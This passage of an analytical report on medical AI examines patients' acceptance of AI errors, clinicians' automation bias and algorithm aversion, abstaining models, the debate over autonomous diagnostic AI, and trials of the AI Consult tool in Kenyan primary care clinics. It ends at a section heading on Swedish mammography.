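Longoni and Bonezzi concluded that people resisted AI even when it performed better than a person, because one group of participants supported a more accurate person more strongly than the other group supported an equally accurate computer. A published reply objected that all six ratings in the table are above 4. On average, therefore, participants preferred the more accurate computer to the less accurate person. This remains true after allowing for sampling error, although the weakest result, for a slightly better computer in skin cancer screening, could be as low as 4.07.

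The comparison in the reply is the relevant one for a hospital deciding whether to replace current practice with a better model. Longoni and Bonezzi's comparison would be relevant if the hospital could hire a doctor as good as the model. Together, the ratings suggest that people are biased against computer providers, but that a clear lead in accuracy outweighs this bias. When the computer and the person were equally accurate, participants tended to prefer the person, and that preference causes no extra errors.

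Even with an average above 4, a large minority may have preferred the person when the computer was only slightly better. Most hospital models have a small or uncertain lead over clinicians, so patients will probably disagree about these models.

The worry that a machine will overlook what is unusual about a patient, called uniqueness neglect, seems to explain at least part of the resistance. Longoni and Bonezzi found more resistance among people who considered themselves unusual. The effect disappeared when the researchers described the machine's care as personalised, when the machine only supported a human's decision, or when participants were considering care for somebody else. The last result is a problem for basing policy on this worry, because if most people think a machine is good enough for others but not for themselves, many of them are probably overestimating how unusual they are.

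The worry is justified for some patients, because a model may lack a decisive fact about them, as in Meehl's example of the broken leg, or its developers may have had little data on people like them. But people are not very good at recognising the second problem. In Bracic and colleagues' experiment, people were 11.9 percentage points more likely to choose a visit when told that the training data represented the American population. Telling them that the data came disproportionately from white, male and wealthy people made no significant difference compared with giving no information.

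Distrust can also make a model less accurate. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare’s AI problem isn’t technology, it’s trust* describes an experiment in which people reported the symptoms of an imaginary illness. Those who thought they were writing to an AI tool described them less well than those who thought they were writing to a doctor. A model that does well on complete written cases may therefore do worse with real patients who doubt it, and its errors will seem to confirm their doubts.

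### Forgiveness and blame

*Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* reports interviews with 16 women at a Stockholm hospital where an AI system was already reading mammograms alongside radiologists. Many of the women would accept AI if it found more cancers than radiologists did. But they were much more forgiving of a cancer missed by a radiologist than of one missed by AI, because they expected people to make mistakes, whereas most expected medical technology not to.

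Two of the women gave a stronger reason, which was that a radiologist who has a bad day may miss a few cancers, but a fault in the software could affect everyone it screens. A few others thought it unreasonable to expect radiologists or software to be perfect.

The women also preferred more false alarms to more missed cancers, even after the interviewer explained that a more sensitive setting would call back many healthy women. If they felt the same way about the condition in the running example, most of them would probably want current practice, which finds ten more ill patients. They would be objecting to the kind of error the model makes, and could object to a human doctor who made the same errors. The researchers invited 63 women, and most of those who agreed to an interview had high trust in health care, so other women may be less willing to accept AI or extra tests.

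Experiments on blame suggest that hospitals have reason to worry about how people will react to AI errors. In their first study, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge a hospital after an AI system, a doctor or both had harmed a patient. People held the hospital more responsible, and were more inclined to take legal action, when AI was involved than when only a doctor was.

In the second study, the researchers varied how the doctor and the AI system had worked together. In one version, the system did the main work and the doctor had a limited supervisory role. In another, the doctor reviewed the system's answer. In a third, the doctor made an independent assessment and combined it with the system's advice. People blamed the hospital least in the third version and were less likely to say they would complain. These reactions concern responsibility for a harm that has already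 happened, so they are not evidence that the third arrangement prevents more errors.

Greater blame for a model's errors could discourage a hospital from using a better model. In the running example, switching to the model cuts errors from 130 to 95 per 1,000 patients. But the hospital would receive more complaints if each of the model's errors were over 37% more likely to cause one than an error under current practice.

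Individual doctors also face pressure from legal liability. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. The cases involved a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and one who missed a chest abnormality in a patient who later died. Michael Bernstein, the lead author, warns that missing something AI has correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI. Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026) reports a similar finding.

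A hospital may fear lawsuits if it adopts a model, and its doctors may fear them if they overrule it, so a doctor might follow the model despite having good reason not to. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* explains that the way a radiologist uses AI can also affect how people judge liability. Hospitals could therefore reduce the pressure to follow the model by having doctors record their own assessment and their reasons for departing from it.

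### How far these preferences should bind a hospital

In the introduction to *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, Arvidsson and colleagues observe that developers now largely decide for themselves how accurate a model must be, and that it is often unclear how far they have considered users' preferences. Even an imperfect survey of those preferences is likely to be an improvement.

Patients' preferences about the kinds of error should carry a lot of weight, because patients suffer the harm from a missed cancer or an unnecessary biopsy. If they would accept more false alarms to have fewer misses, the hospital should adjust the cut-off or choose another model, unless the extra tests would take too much care away from other patients.

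Requiring a machine to make fewer errors than a person needs more justification, because the same kind of error usually does the same harm whoever makes it. One good justification is uncertainty about how the model will perform locally. Chen and colleagues found that models make more errors on average outside the places where they were developed. A hospital may reasonably want a large lead in published tests so that some of it is likely to remain in local use. Adopting a model by mistake also does more harm if the model has a fault that affects every patient in the same way. But both are reasons to test the model locally and monitor it, and the case for an extra margin weakens as good local results accumulate.

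Another justification is that patients who distrust a model may stay away. About 75% of invited women attend breast screening in Sweden. If AI found 5% more cancers among those who attended, a fall in attendance to about 71% would cancel the gain, assuming the women who stayed away had the same cancer risk as the others. A hospital should take that possibility seriously, but it needs evidence about attendance, and asking patients what error rates they accept does not provide it. The women in the Stockholm interviews indicated they would keep attending.

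When a stricter standard rules out an otherwise acceptable model, the errors that model would have prevented still occur. Suppose 1,000 people with chest pain seek help and 100 of them have an emergency. The table compares the nurse from the Swedish survey with three invented models.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Emergencies missed | Needless referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 84% | 34% | 16 | 594 |
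| Slightly better model | 90% | 42% | 10 | 522 |
| Model with few false alarms | 94% | 90% | 6 | 90 |
| Model that just satisfies the physicians | 95% | 50% | 5 | 450 |

None of the models satisfies the Swedish public, who wanted no missed emergencies. If the slightly better model is the only one available, rejecting it means missing six more emergencies and making 72 more needless referrals per 1,000 patients. The physicians' minimum of 95 emergencies found would also rule out the model with few false alarms, which finds 94. The model that just meets this minimum finds one more emergency but leads to 360 more needless referrals. Some physicians might accept that exchange when the emergency is a heart attack, but nobody asked them.

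A stricter standard does the most harm where patients have no nurse or doctor to assess them. Arvidsson and colleagues point out that even a modestly accurate system can be valuable if it reduces workload or brings care to more people. Bracic and colleagues warn that a strong preference for having a clinician present limits what AI can do for places that are short of clinicians. People who answer surveys about acceptable errors may have a good doctor nearby, and they are not the ones harmed if their answers deprive someone else of care. Lenskjold and colleagues, after early problems with the knee program, concluded that AI does not necessarily need a lower error rate than people if it maintains a reasonable standard and helps departments that are short of staff.

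If some patients prefer a clinician, that is a weak reason to withhold the model from those who would choose it. Before rejecting a model because of a survey, a hospital should show people how the errors of the model and current practice compare. For the running example, it could describe two clinics only by their missed cases and false alarms, and ask people which they would attend. It could then reveal which clinic uses the model and ask again. Any change in the answers would show how much people object to the use of a model, apart from the errors it makes.

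## Whether clinicians catch the model's errors

Many patients want a clinician to check a model's predictions, and hospitals often present that check as the safeguard against the model's mistakes. The check can fail if a clinician accepts wrong advice when unaided judgement would have been better (automation bias), or rejects correct advice, which algorithm aversion makes more likely. The check is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than it causes.

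Suppose a model is wrong about a share e of patients. Reviewers correct a share c of its wrong predictions and spoil a share s of its right ones. Then

accuracy after review = (1 − e) × (1 − s) + e × c

and review improves accuracy only when

e × c > (1 − e) × s

The more accurate the model, the more selective reviewers have to be about overruling it. In the running example, reviewers who correct 40% of the model's 95 errors fix 38 of them, so they improve accuracy only if they overturn fewer than 38 of its 905 right predictions, or about 4%. If the model were wrong about only ten patients in 1,000, the same reviewers would fix four errors and would have to overturn fewer than four of the 990 right predictions, or about 0.4%.

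Which patients clinicians review also matters. A clinic might save time by having them review only the patients the model flags. They could then cancel false alarms but couldn't find cases the model missed. In the earlier count of errors, the model flags 50 ill patients and 45 healthy ones. Clinicians judging for themselves would have flagged only 35 of those ill patients and 25 of the healthy ones. If they cancel every flag they disagree with, they remove 20 false alarms but lose 15 real cases.

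This kind of review makes the clinic more accurate, reducing total errors from 95 to 90. But it lowers net benefit from 45 to about 32 per 1,000 patients at a threshold of 10%, and from 35 to about 27 at a threshold of 25%. The review is worth having only if a missed case is less than 1.33 times as bad as a false alarm.

That calculation assumes that clinicians ignore the flag when they make up their minds. Experiments show that they often don't.

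### Accepting wrong advice

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, asked 265 physicians to diagnose eight chest X-rays each. Every X-ray came with advice, which was wrong for two of the eight. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians it came from an AI system and others it came from an experienced radiologist.

Physicians did much worse with wrong advice than with right advice, whether or not it was labelled as coming from AI. Among radiologists, about 28% got both of the wrongly advised cases wrong and 28% got both right. Among doctors in internal and emergency medicine, about 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from AI, but they were no better at resisting it when it was wrong. A doctor's stated scepticism about AI is therefore weak evidence that the doctor will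 catch its mistakes.

Training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

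Physicians who received sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The adjusted gap in the accuracy of their first-choice diagnoses was 18 points. These gaps are averages over all six cases, but only three cases contained errors. If those three account for the whole loss, first-choice accuracy in them was about 37 points lower.

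Neither experiment had a group of physicians working without advice, so part of the gap may come from sound advice helping one group rather than flawed advice making the other perform worse.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, did include unaided decisions. They gave 259 American hospital clinicians descriptions of real patients who were struggling to breathe and might have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these or none. Each condition has its own treatment. The researchers singled out some of the model's predictions as potentially harmful, and nearly all of these were wrong. On the corresponding treatment decisions, clinicians working alone were right 62% of the time. Clinicians who saw the predictions were right 50% of the time, so the wrong predictions led them to make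 mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

In all these experiments, the predictions were wrong far more often than a good model's would be. If a model is wrong in 10% of decisions, and its wrong predictions lower clinicians' accuracy on those decisions by 12 percentage points, they lower overall accuracy by 1.2 points. The gain from its correct predictions could easily be larger. But clinicians who rarely see the model err may check it less carefully than participants in an experiment do.

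### Rejecting right advice

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), three professors and ten residents (doctors in specialist training) at a hospital in Seoul made diagnoses from 100 photographs of eardrums. Three months later they assessed the same photographs again with an AI system's answers in view. They got the main diagnosis right in 64% of the 1,300 readings without the AI and in 90% with it.

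With the AI's help, clinicians corrected 384 of their initial errors but changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. The AI's answer was wrong in 13 of those 46 cases and matched the clinician's original, correct diagnosis in the other 33. Yi and colleagues attribute those 33 changes to the ordinary inconsistency of people who read the same image twice.

The AI alone was right about 95 of the 100 photographs, so it would have been right in 1,235 of the 1,300 readings. The clinicians using it were right in 1,171. Judging from the published counts, they corrected about 35 of its 65 wrong answers and went against about 100 of its 1,235 right ones. In the formula, c was about 54% and s about 8%. With an AI this accurate, the clinicians' review would have improved on its answers only if s had been below 3%.

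Yi and colleagues also looked at the 499 readings in which a clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. The clinicians adopted the AI's answer in 395 of these and were right 96% of the time. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right 32% of the time. Of these rejections, professors were right in 11 of 26, senior residents in 14 of 30, and junior residents in 8 of 48.

Several features of the study favoured the AI. Its developers had trained it on images from the same hospital, and the researchers had discarded any photograph on which their two reference experts disagreed, which probably removed many of the hardest. The clinicians saw one still image, knew nothing else about the patient, and typically spent three seconds on it. A doctor who could examine the ear and talk to the patient might catch more of the AI's mistakes. Everyone completed the two sessions in the same order,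 so practice may explain some of the improvement.

### Who answers first

A good model may not help doctors much if they do not know how to use it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) let some physicians consult ChatGPT on written cases. *AI Outperforms AI-Assisted Doctors in Diagnostic Reasoning* reports that those physicians scored 76%, the others scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%.

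Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same cases and scoring to test whether a better arrangement would help. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to compare its own analysis with the physician's, point out where they disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. Of the 70 American physicians, 27 saw the AI's answer before giving their own and 43 gave their own answer first.

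| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physicians with AI, physician answering first | 82% |
| Physicians with AI, AI answering first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The score without AI comes from the 43 physicians who gave an initial answer before seeing the AI's. The gap between answering first and seeing the AI's answer first could be due to chance, and so could the AI's small lead over the physicians who used it. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first.

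Everett and colleagues credit their design for the improvement on the 2024 result, but the doctors also differed. In the earlier trial, 32% had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one.

Having physicians answer before they see the AI's advice shows how the advice changes their decisions. After they saw it, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12.

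The order also affects the AI's answers. In a sample of cases where the AI received the physician's answer along with the case, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it answered without seeing them. Telling the AI to disregard the physician's view did not reliably prevent this. So when a doctor types in a suspected diagnosis and the AI agrees, that agreement is not an independent second opinion.

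A hospital could avoid both problems by first getting independent answers from the clinician and the model, as in a paired-error audit.

Reviews find that AI usually helps clinicians, but that clinicians using AI seldom do better than the AI alone. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found that teams of clinicians and AI rarely combined their strengths fully. Teams benefited more when clinicians looked at the case and the AI's output at the same time. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined studies of clinicians working with language models and found that the teams did not consistently outperform the model alone. The quality of written records improved, but rates of factual error were about 26% to 36%, and three studies that measured time found no overall saving.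 Wang and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain.

Clinicians can still add to a model's accuracy. Zöller and colleagues used a fixed rule to merge physicians' lists of diagnoses with language models' lists, and the merged lists were more accurate than those of physicians or models alone. The physicians made their lists without seeing the models' answers, so those answers could not mislead them, and the fixed rule kept anyone from overruling a right answer on a hunch. Clinicians may therefore help more by giving an independent opinion to combine with the model's output than by making the final decision.

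### Models that abstain when unsure

Another way to limit automation bias is to hide the predictions most likely to be wrong. In selective prediction, a model gives an answer only when a measure of its confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise, the clinician decides without it. Raising the threshold means fewer answers, but a smaller share of them will be wrong if higher confidence goes with higher accuracy.

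Suppose the model in the running example abstains on the 100 patients with the least certain predictions, and 40 of its 95 errors are among them. It still makes 55 errors on the other 900. If clinicians get 30 of the 100 wrong, the total falls to 85. Researchers usually evaluate selective prediction this way, using decisions that clinicians made without a model. The calculation assumes that clinicians who know a model has abstained will decide as they would have without one.

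Jabbour and colleagues tested that assumption in the experiment on breathing problems. Each clinician first judged three patients without the model and then six with it. For about half the clinicians, the software replaced potentially harmful predictions with a message that the model "defers to you". It still showed its predictions about the patient's other possible conditions. These are the results for the predictions the software would withhold:

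| | No model | Prediction shown | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

When the model abstained, clinicians recovered some of the lost accuracy. They gave unneeded treatment about as often as they did without a model, but missed needed treatment as often as when they saw the wrong predictions. Overall accuracy was 55% with abstention and 62% without a model, a difference that was not statistically significant. The increase in missed treatments was statistically significant.

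In the running example, a similar loss of seven points on the 100 withheld patients would bring total errors to 92. Abstaining would still lead to fewer errors than the model's 95, but more of the errors might be missed cases. That could be worse overall for patients with breathing problems, since Jabbour and colleagues suggest that undertreating them may do more harm than overtreating them.

When the model showed no prediction for a condition, clinicians may have inferred that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that a missing prediction did not mean this. Or they may have thought more readily of the conditions for which the screen did show a prediction. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice and by only two among those who had. This suggests that experience helps, but the experienced group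 was small and included more physicians and older people, so something else may explain the difference.

The experiment also gave the software an advantage no real model has, because the researchers knew the right answers and could withhold every wrong prediction. Only about 11% of the predictions they withheld were right. A real model has to withhold predictions based on its estimated confidence, which will sometimes be high when the prediction is wrong. A hospital that wants its model to withhold uncertain predictions should measure missed treatments as well as accuracy, and could require clinicians to record a decision about each condition for which the model gives no prediction.

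### The dispute over AI working alone

In August 2026, *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. It rejects the idea that a clinician should always supervise. The argument runs as follows:

1. Language models already match or outperform physicians at five mental tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease.
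2. The gap will widen, because AI is improving quickly and physicians who rely on it may lose their skills.
3. Where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together.
4. So for these tasks, AI alone is likely to become the best care available.

Emanuel and colleagues expect AI to be ready for this in some areas of medicine, perhaps many, by 2030.

The third step concerns review. As evidence for it, Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical. The meta-analysis found that adding AI helped where people were better than the AI, but that adding people made results worse where the AI was better. Emanuel and colleagues also cite the review by Liu and colleagues, which supports a weaker claim, because a team that fails to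 outperform the AI may still equal it.

The formula for review predicts this result, which Emanuel and colleagues call paradoxical. The models in the experiments by Qazi, Goh and Everett are now old, and review should be harder to justify for newer models that make fewer errors. The third step need not always hold, however, because c and s depend on how clinicians work. Reviewers could improve on even a very accurate model if they overruled it only for facts as decisive as Meehl's broken leg.

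The article's supporters can also cite chess, where by 2017 computers alone had surpassed even the best teams of people and computers. But unlike a chess program, which has the whole board as input, a medical model depends on someone to supply the facts.

The physician Robert Wachter, whose book predicts that AI-aided physicians will provide the best care, makes this his main objection. He agrees that AI will often do better than doctors when it has a curated set of facts, and that doctors may then hinder it. But he cites an Oxford study in which models did much worse when laypeople described a case to them than when given a written summary. He also thinks doctors contribute a lot besides diagnoses and prescriptions.

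Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply in Wachter (2026), *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*. They object that the laypeople in the Oxford study were passing on someone else's symptoms, and that one of them turned "the worst headache" of a person's life into a "bad headache". They also cite a study of Google's AMIE system, in which expert physicians rated the AI's questioning of patients favourably 97% of the time, compared with 50% for physicians' questioning. Actors played the patients in that study, and they may describe symptoms more clearly than frightened people who are really ill.

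Their best evidence comes from Zeltzer's study of 461 real visits. An AI system questioned patients in an online chat and recommended treatment. Physicians then saw the patients and could consult the AI's recommendations, yet their own recommendations were worse than the AI's. This is close to the comparison needed to settle the dispute, but some physicians may not have read the AI's recommendations, and the study did not measure how the patients fared afterwards.

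The American Medical Association (AMA) holds that physicians must stay involved. IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026) reports that AMA chief executive John Whyte objected to a JAMA paper claiming that AI has surpassed physicians. He said that some of the studies it cites are simulations, not blinded trials, and that some contradict its conclusion. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, Whyte also asks whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. Many people would not, but that is not evidence about which kind of care is safer.

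Sumant Ranji goes further in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. He argues that most of the evidence concerns steps in care, such as choosing a test or following a guideline, and that improving measurable steps has often failed to make patients healthier. His example is a Kenyan trial in which AI advice improved clinicians' records but not the main health outcome. The trial tested clinicians using AI, so its result is at least as much a reason not to assume that supervised AI helps patients as it is a reason to doubt AI alone.

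Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations. Two of them also have a financial stake in the answer. According to Medical Economics, Neal Khosla runs the AI company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. In Khosla Ventures' *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, he discloses an investment in a start-up where doctors supervise AI assistants, so he could profit from that arrangement too. The AMA represents physicians, whose work and income are at stake. These interests are reason to examine each side's evidence closely, but they don't show which side is right.

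To justify using AI alone, its supporters would have to show that real patients do at least as well with it as with the same AI under a clinician's review. Most studies cannot show this because they compare AI with physicians working alone. The results would also have to cover rare, severe harms, because an AI system that does better on average could still occasionally make a fatal mistake that any reviewer would have stopped.

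Anyone who defends having clinicians review the AI's output has to show that clinicians working at their normal pace prevent more harm by correcting the AI than they cause by overruling it when it is right. Examples of AI errors don't show this, because reviewers make errors too. Doctors also comfort patients, examine them and explain their choices, but a hospital could keep doctors for that work and still leave some diagnoses to the AI.

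A randomised trial could establish whether clinician review reduces harm in a particular task, but it would have to be large. If 1% of patients suffered serious harm with AI alone and 0.8% with a clinician reviewing, the trial would need about 35,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hospitals that already use supervised AI could start with a cheaper study, recording every case in which a clinician overrules the AI and asking a panel to judge which answer was right without knowing which came from the AI. Patients would still receive the reviewed decision, and the hospital would learn roughly how many errors its reviewers correct and how many they introduce.

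## Whether more accurate advice improves patients' health

More accurate advice improves patients' health only if clinicians see it and follow it, following it changes the patient's care, and the changed care works. Sepsis alerts, for example, often don't change care because doctors have already started antibiotics. A study of accuracy compares a model's predictions with the truth about each patient, so it doesn't measure whether the model improves health. That requires a study comparing the health of patients whose clinicians had the model with that of similar patients whose clinicians did not.

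Only some of the additional ill patients a model identifies will end up healthier, because some of the potential benefit is lost at each step between the flag and the outcome. In the running example, the model finds 15 ill patients per 1,000 whom current practice misses. Suppose clinicians keep judging patients as before but also receive the model's flags. They might see the flag for 12 of the 15 and act on it for nine. Three of the nine might have come back a day later and received the same treatment anyway, which leaves six whose care really changes. If the treatment prevents serious harm in a third of them, two patients per 1,000 are better off. If clinicians saw and acted on false alarms at the same rates, they would also act on 12 of the model's 20 additional false alarms, which might harm some of those patients.

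### AI Consult in Kenya

Researchers have followed most of these steps for AI Consult, a tool that Penda Health uses in its primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and often has no doctor to ask. As the officer types up the visit, AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the notes. A green mark means it has found no problem. A yellow mark offers advice that the officer can open or ignore, and a red mark brings up a warning that the officer must acknowledge before going on.

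Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which every step from alert to treatment worked. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert from the tool prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur and sent him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect and started treatment.

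In another case, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen levels died. The software had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and a further check of the infant's breathing, but it did not display alerts reliably at the time, and Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician had seen them (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2025).

Korom and colleagues studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had given the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians, who knew nothing about the tool, then rated the records of 5,666 visits. From March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Judging from the published figures, diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and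 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%.

Penda had to work hard to get clinicians to see and follow the advice. In an earlier version, clinicians had to press a button to get it, and did so in only about 60% of visits. TIME reports that they often had no time to read the advice or felt they did not need it. Automatic alerts did not solve the problem at first. Clinicians with the tool left a red warning unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as colleagues whose warnings were recorded but not shown to them. Some alerts came too late because the system was slow, and some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine.

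Penda made the software faster, coached its staff and told clinicians how their rate of unresolved warnings compared with their colleagues'. The rate of unresolved warnings then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. Treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool in the first month, which could be chance, but 13% lower afterwards. Penda had also refined its instructions to GPT-4o but kept the same model, so much of the improvement probably came from clinicians using the advice more.

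The physicians rated written records, which may have made the tool look more helpful than it was, because a fuller note can make the same care look better. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool were writing notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than they would have by chance. Ratings by language models showed a larger fall in treatment errors, of 19% to 22%, perhaps because the notes had improved in ways that raise language models' ratings. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

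Evidence about patients' health was much weaker. Penda phoned patients after eight days, and 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered. What patients do after a visit can also be a poor guide to how good their care was. Patients given medicines that raters judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because some had come for an antibiotic and were content to get one.

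### The randomised trial

In April 2025, as the first study ended, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues began a trial designed to measure patients' health. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and included 9,691 of the officers' patients. Research assistants who did not know which officers had the tool phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. The team published the trial in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

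A panel of Kenyan family physicians then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed, meaning that the patient returned with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). But after adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase.

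Reports of the result therefore differ. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw rates, which are slightly worse with the tool, while Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant.

Raw and adjusted figures can point in opposite directions when the two groups come from different mixes of clinics. Suppose a tool cuts failures by a quarter at each of two clinics, but most of the patients treated with it are at the clinic where failures are common:

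| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with few failures | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) |
| Clinic with many failures | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Both clinics | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) | 99 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

The tool helps at both clinics but looks harmful in the totals. Adjusting for clinic compares similar patients, in effect by making the comparison within each clinic and then combining the results.

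The two groups in the Kenyan trial were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients with the tool and 9% of those without it, while another, Pipeline, supplied 2% of those with it and 13% of those without. If treatment failed more often at clinics like Zimmerman, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it is. A few officers with unusually ill patients could also distort the totals.

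The adjusted figure, which was the trial's main analysis, is the better guide, but it depends heavily on the statistical model because there were fewer than 200 failures spread over 103 officers. MJA InSight+ (2026) warns that such methods depend on assumptions about how patients at the same site resemble one another, and advises readers to ask how many groups a trial had and how uneven they were. The method also pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so the finding that estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics is weaker evidence than it sounds.

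### What a rare outcome can show

Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool leads to five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. They planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller fall. On the same assumptions, a trial would need roughly 36,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

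The effect is likely to be small because most of these patients get better whatever the clinician does. About 60% had a fever or an infection, and many such illnesses clear up on their own. In the 2025 study, the tool prevented a treatment error in about seven of every 100 visits. If one in 50 of those errors would have led to a treatment failure, the tool would prevent about 1.4 failures per 1,000 patients, too few for the trial to detect. The tool could still be good value, because the language model cost about four US cents per patient. At that rate, each failure prevented would cost roughly $29, not counting software and staff time.

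Two weeks is also too short to see some benefits. If Njeri had sent the boy with the heart defect home and his cold had cleared up, the visit would probably have counted as a success at a 14-day follow-up.

The trial did measure some of the earlier steps, which take fewer patients to study. Physicians rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in 2,000 records, and the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with the tool. There is less evidence that clinicians acted differently. They handled antibiotics correctly for 42% of feverish patients with the tool and 46% without it. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults assessed with the tool and 5.5% of those assessed without it. Both differences could be due to chance, but neither favours the tool. Spending on antibiotics fell, however, by about 15 cents per patient. The higher ratings may therefore reflect better note-taking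 more than different treatment.

A review of 1,000 red alerts suggests that Penda's officers often did not fully follow good advice. The reviewing physicians judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42 (about 4%). Officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573, and not at all in 232 (23%). The physicians considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. Since officers fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, they must have ignored it or followed only part of it in at least 521 of those 716. Penda's officers seem to have passed over right advice more often than they accepted wrong advice, which is the error clinicians make in experiments on over-reliance.

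The review could not count problems that raised no alert. In the 2025 study, physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits that ended with a red warning about the diagnosis and in 21% of those that ended with a green mark. The colours are informative, but an officer who treats green as proof that the diagnosis is right will be wrong about one time in five, at least by those physicians' standards.

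The panel attributed no serious harm to the tool, and Agweyu and colleagues call it safe but caution that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. Fourteen patients with the tool and 17 without it died or were admitted to hospital, and the interval around that comparison includes nearly double the odds of these outcomes with the tool. The comparison may also understate any benefit, because officers in the two groups worked side by side and could learn from each other, and because Penda already audited its care closely. A newer model might give better advice than GPT-4o, but the advice could help patients only if officers followed it.

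### AI-supported mammography in Sweden

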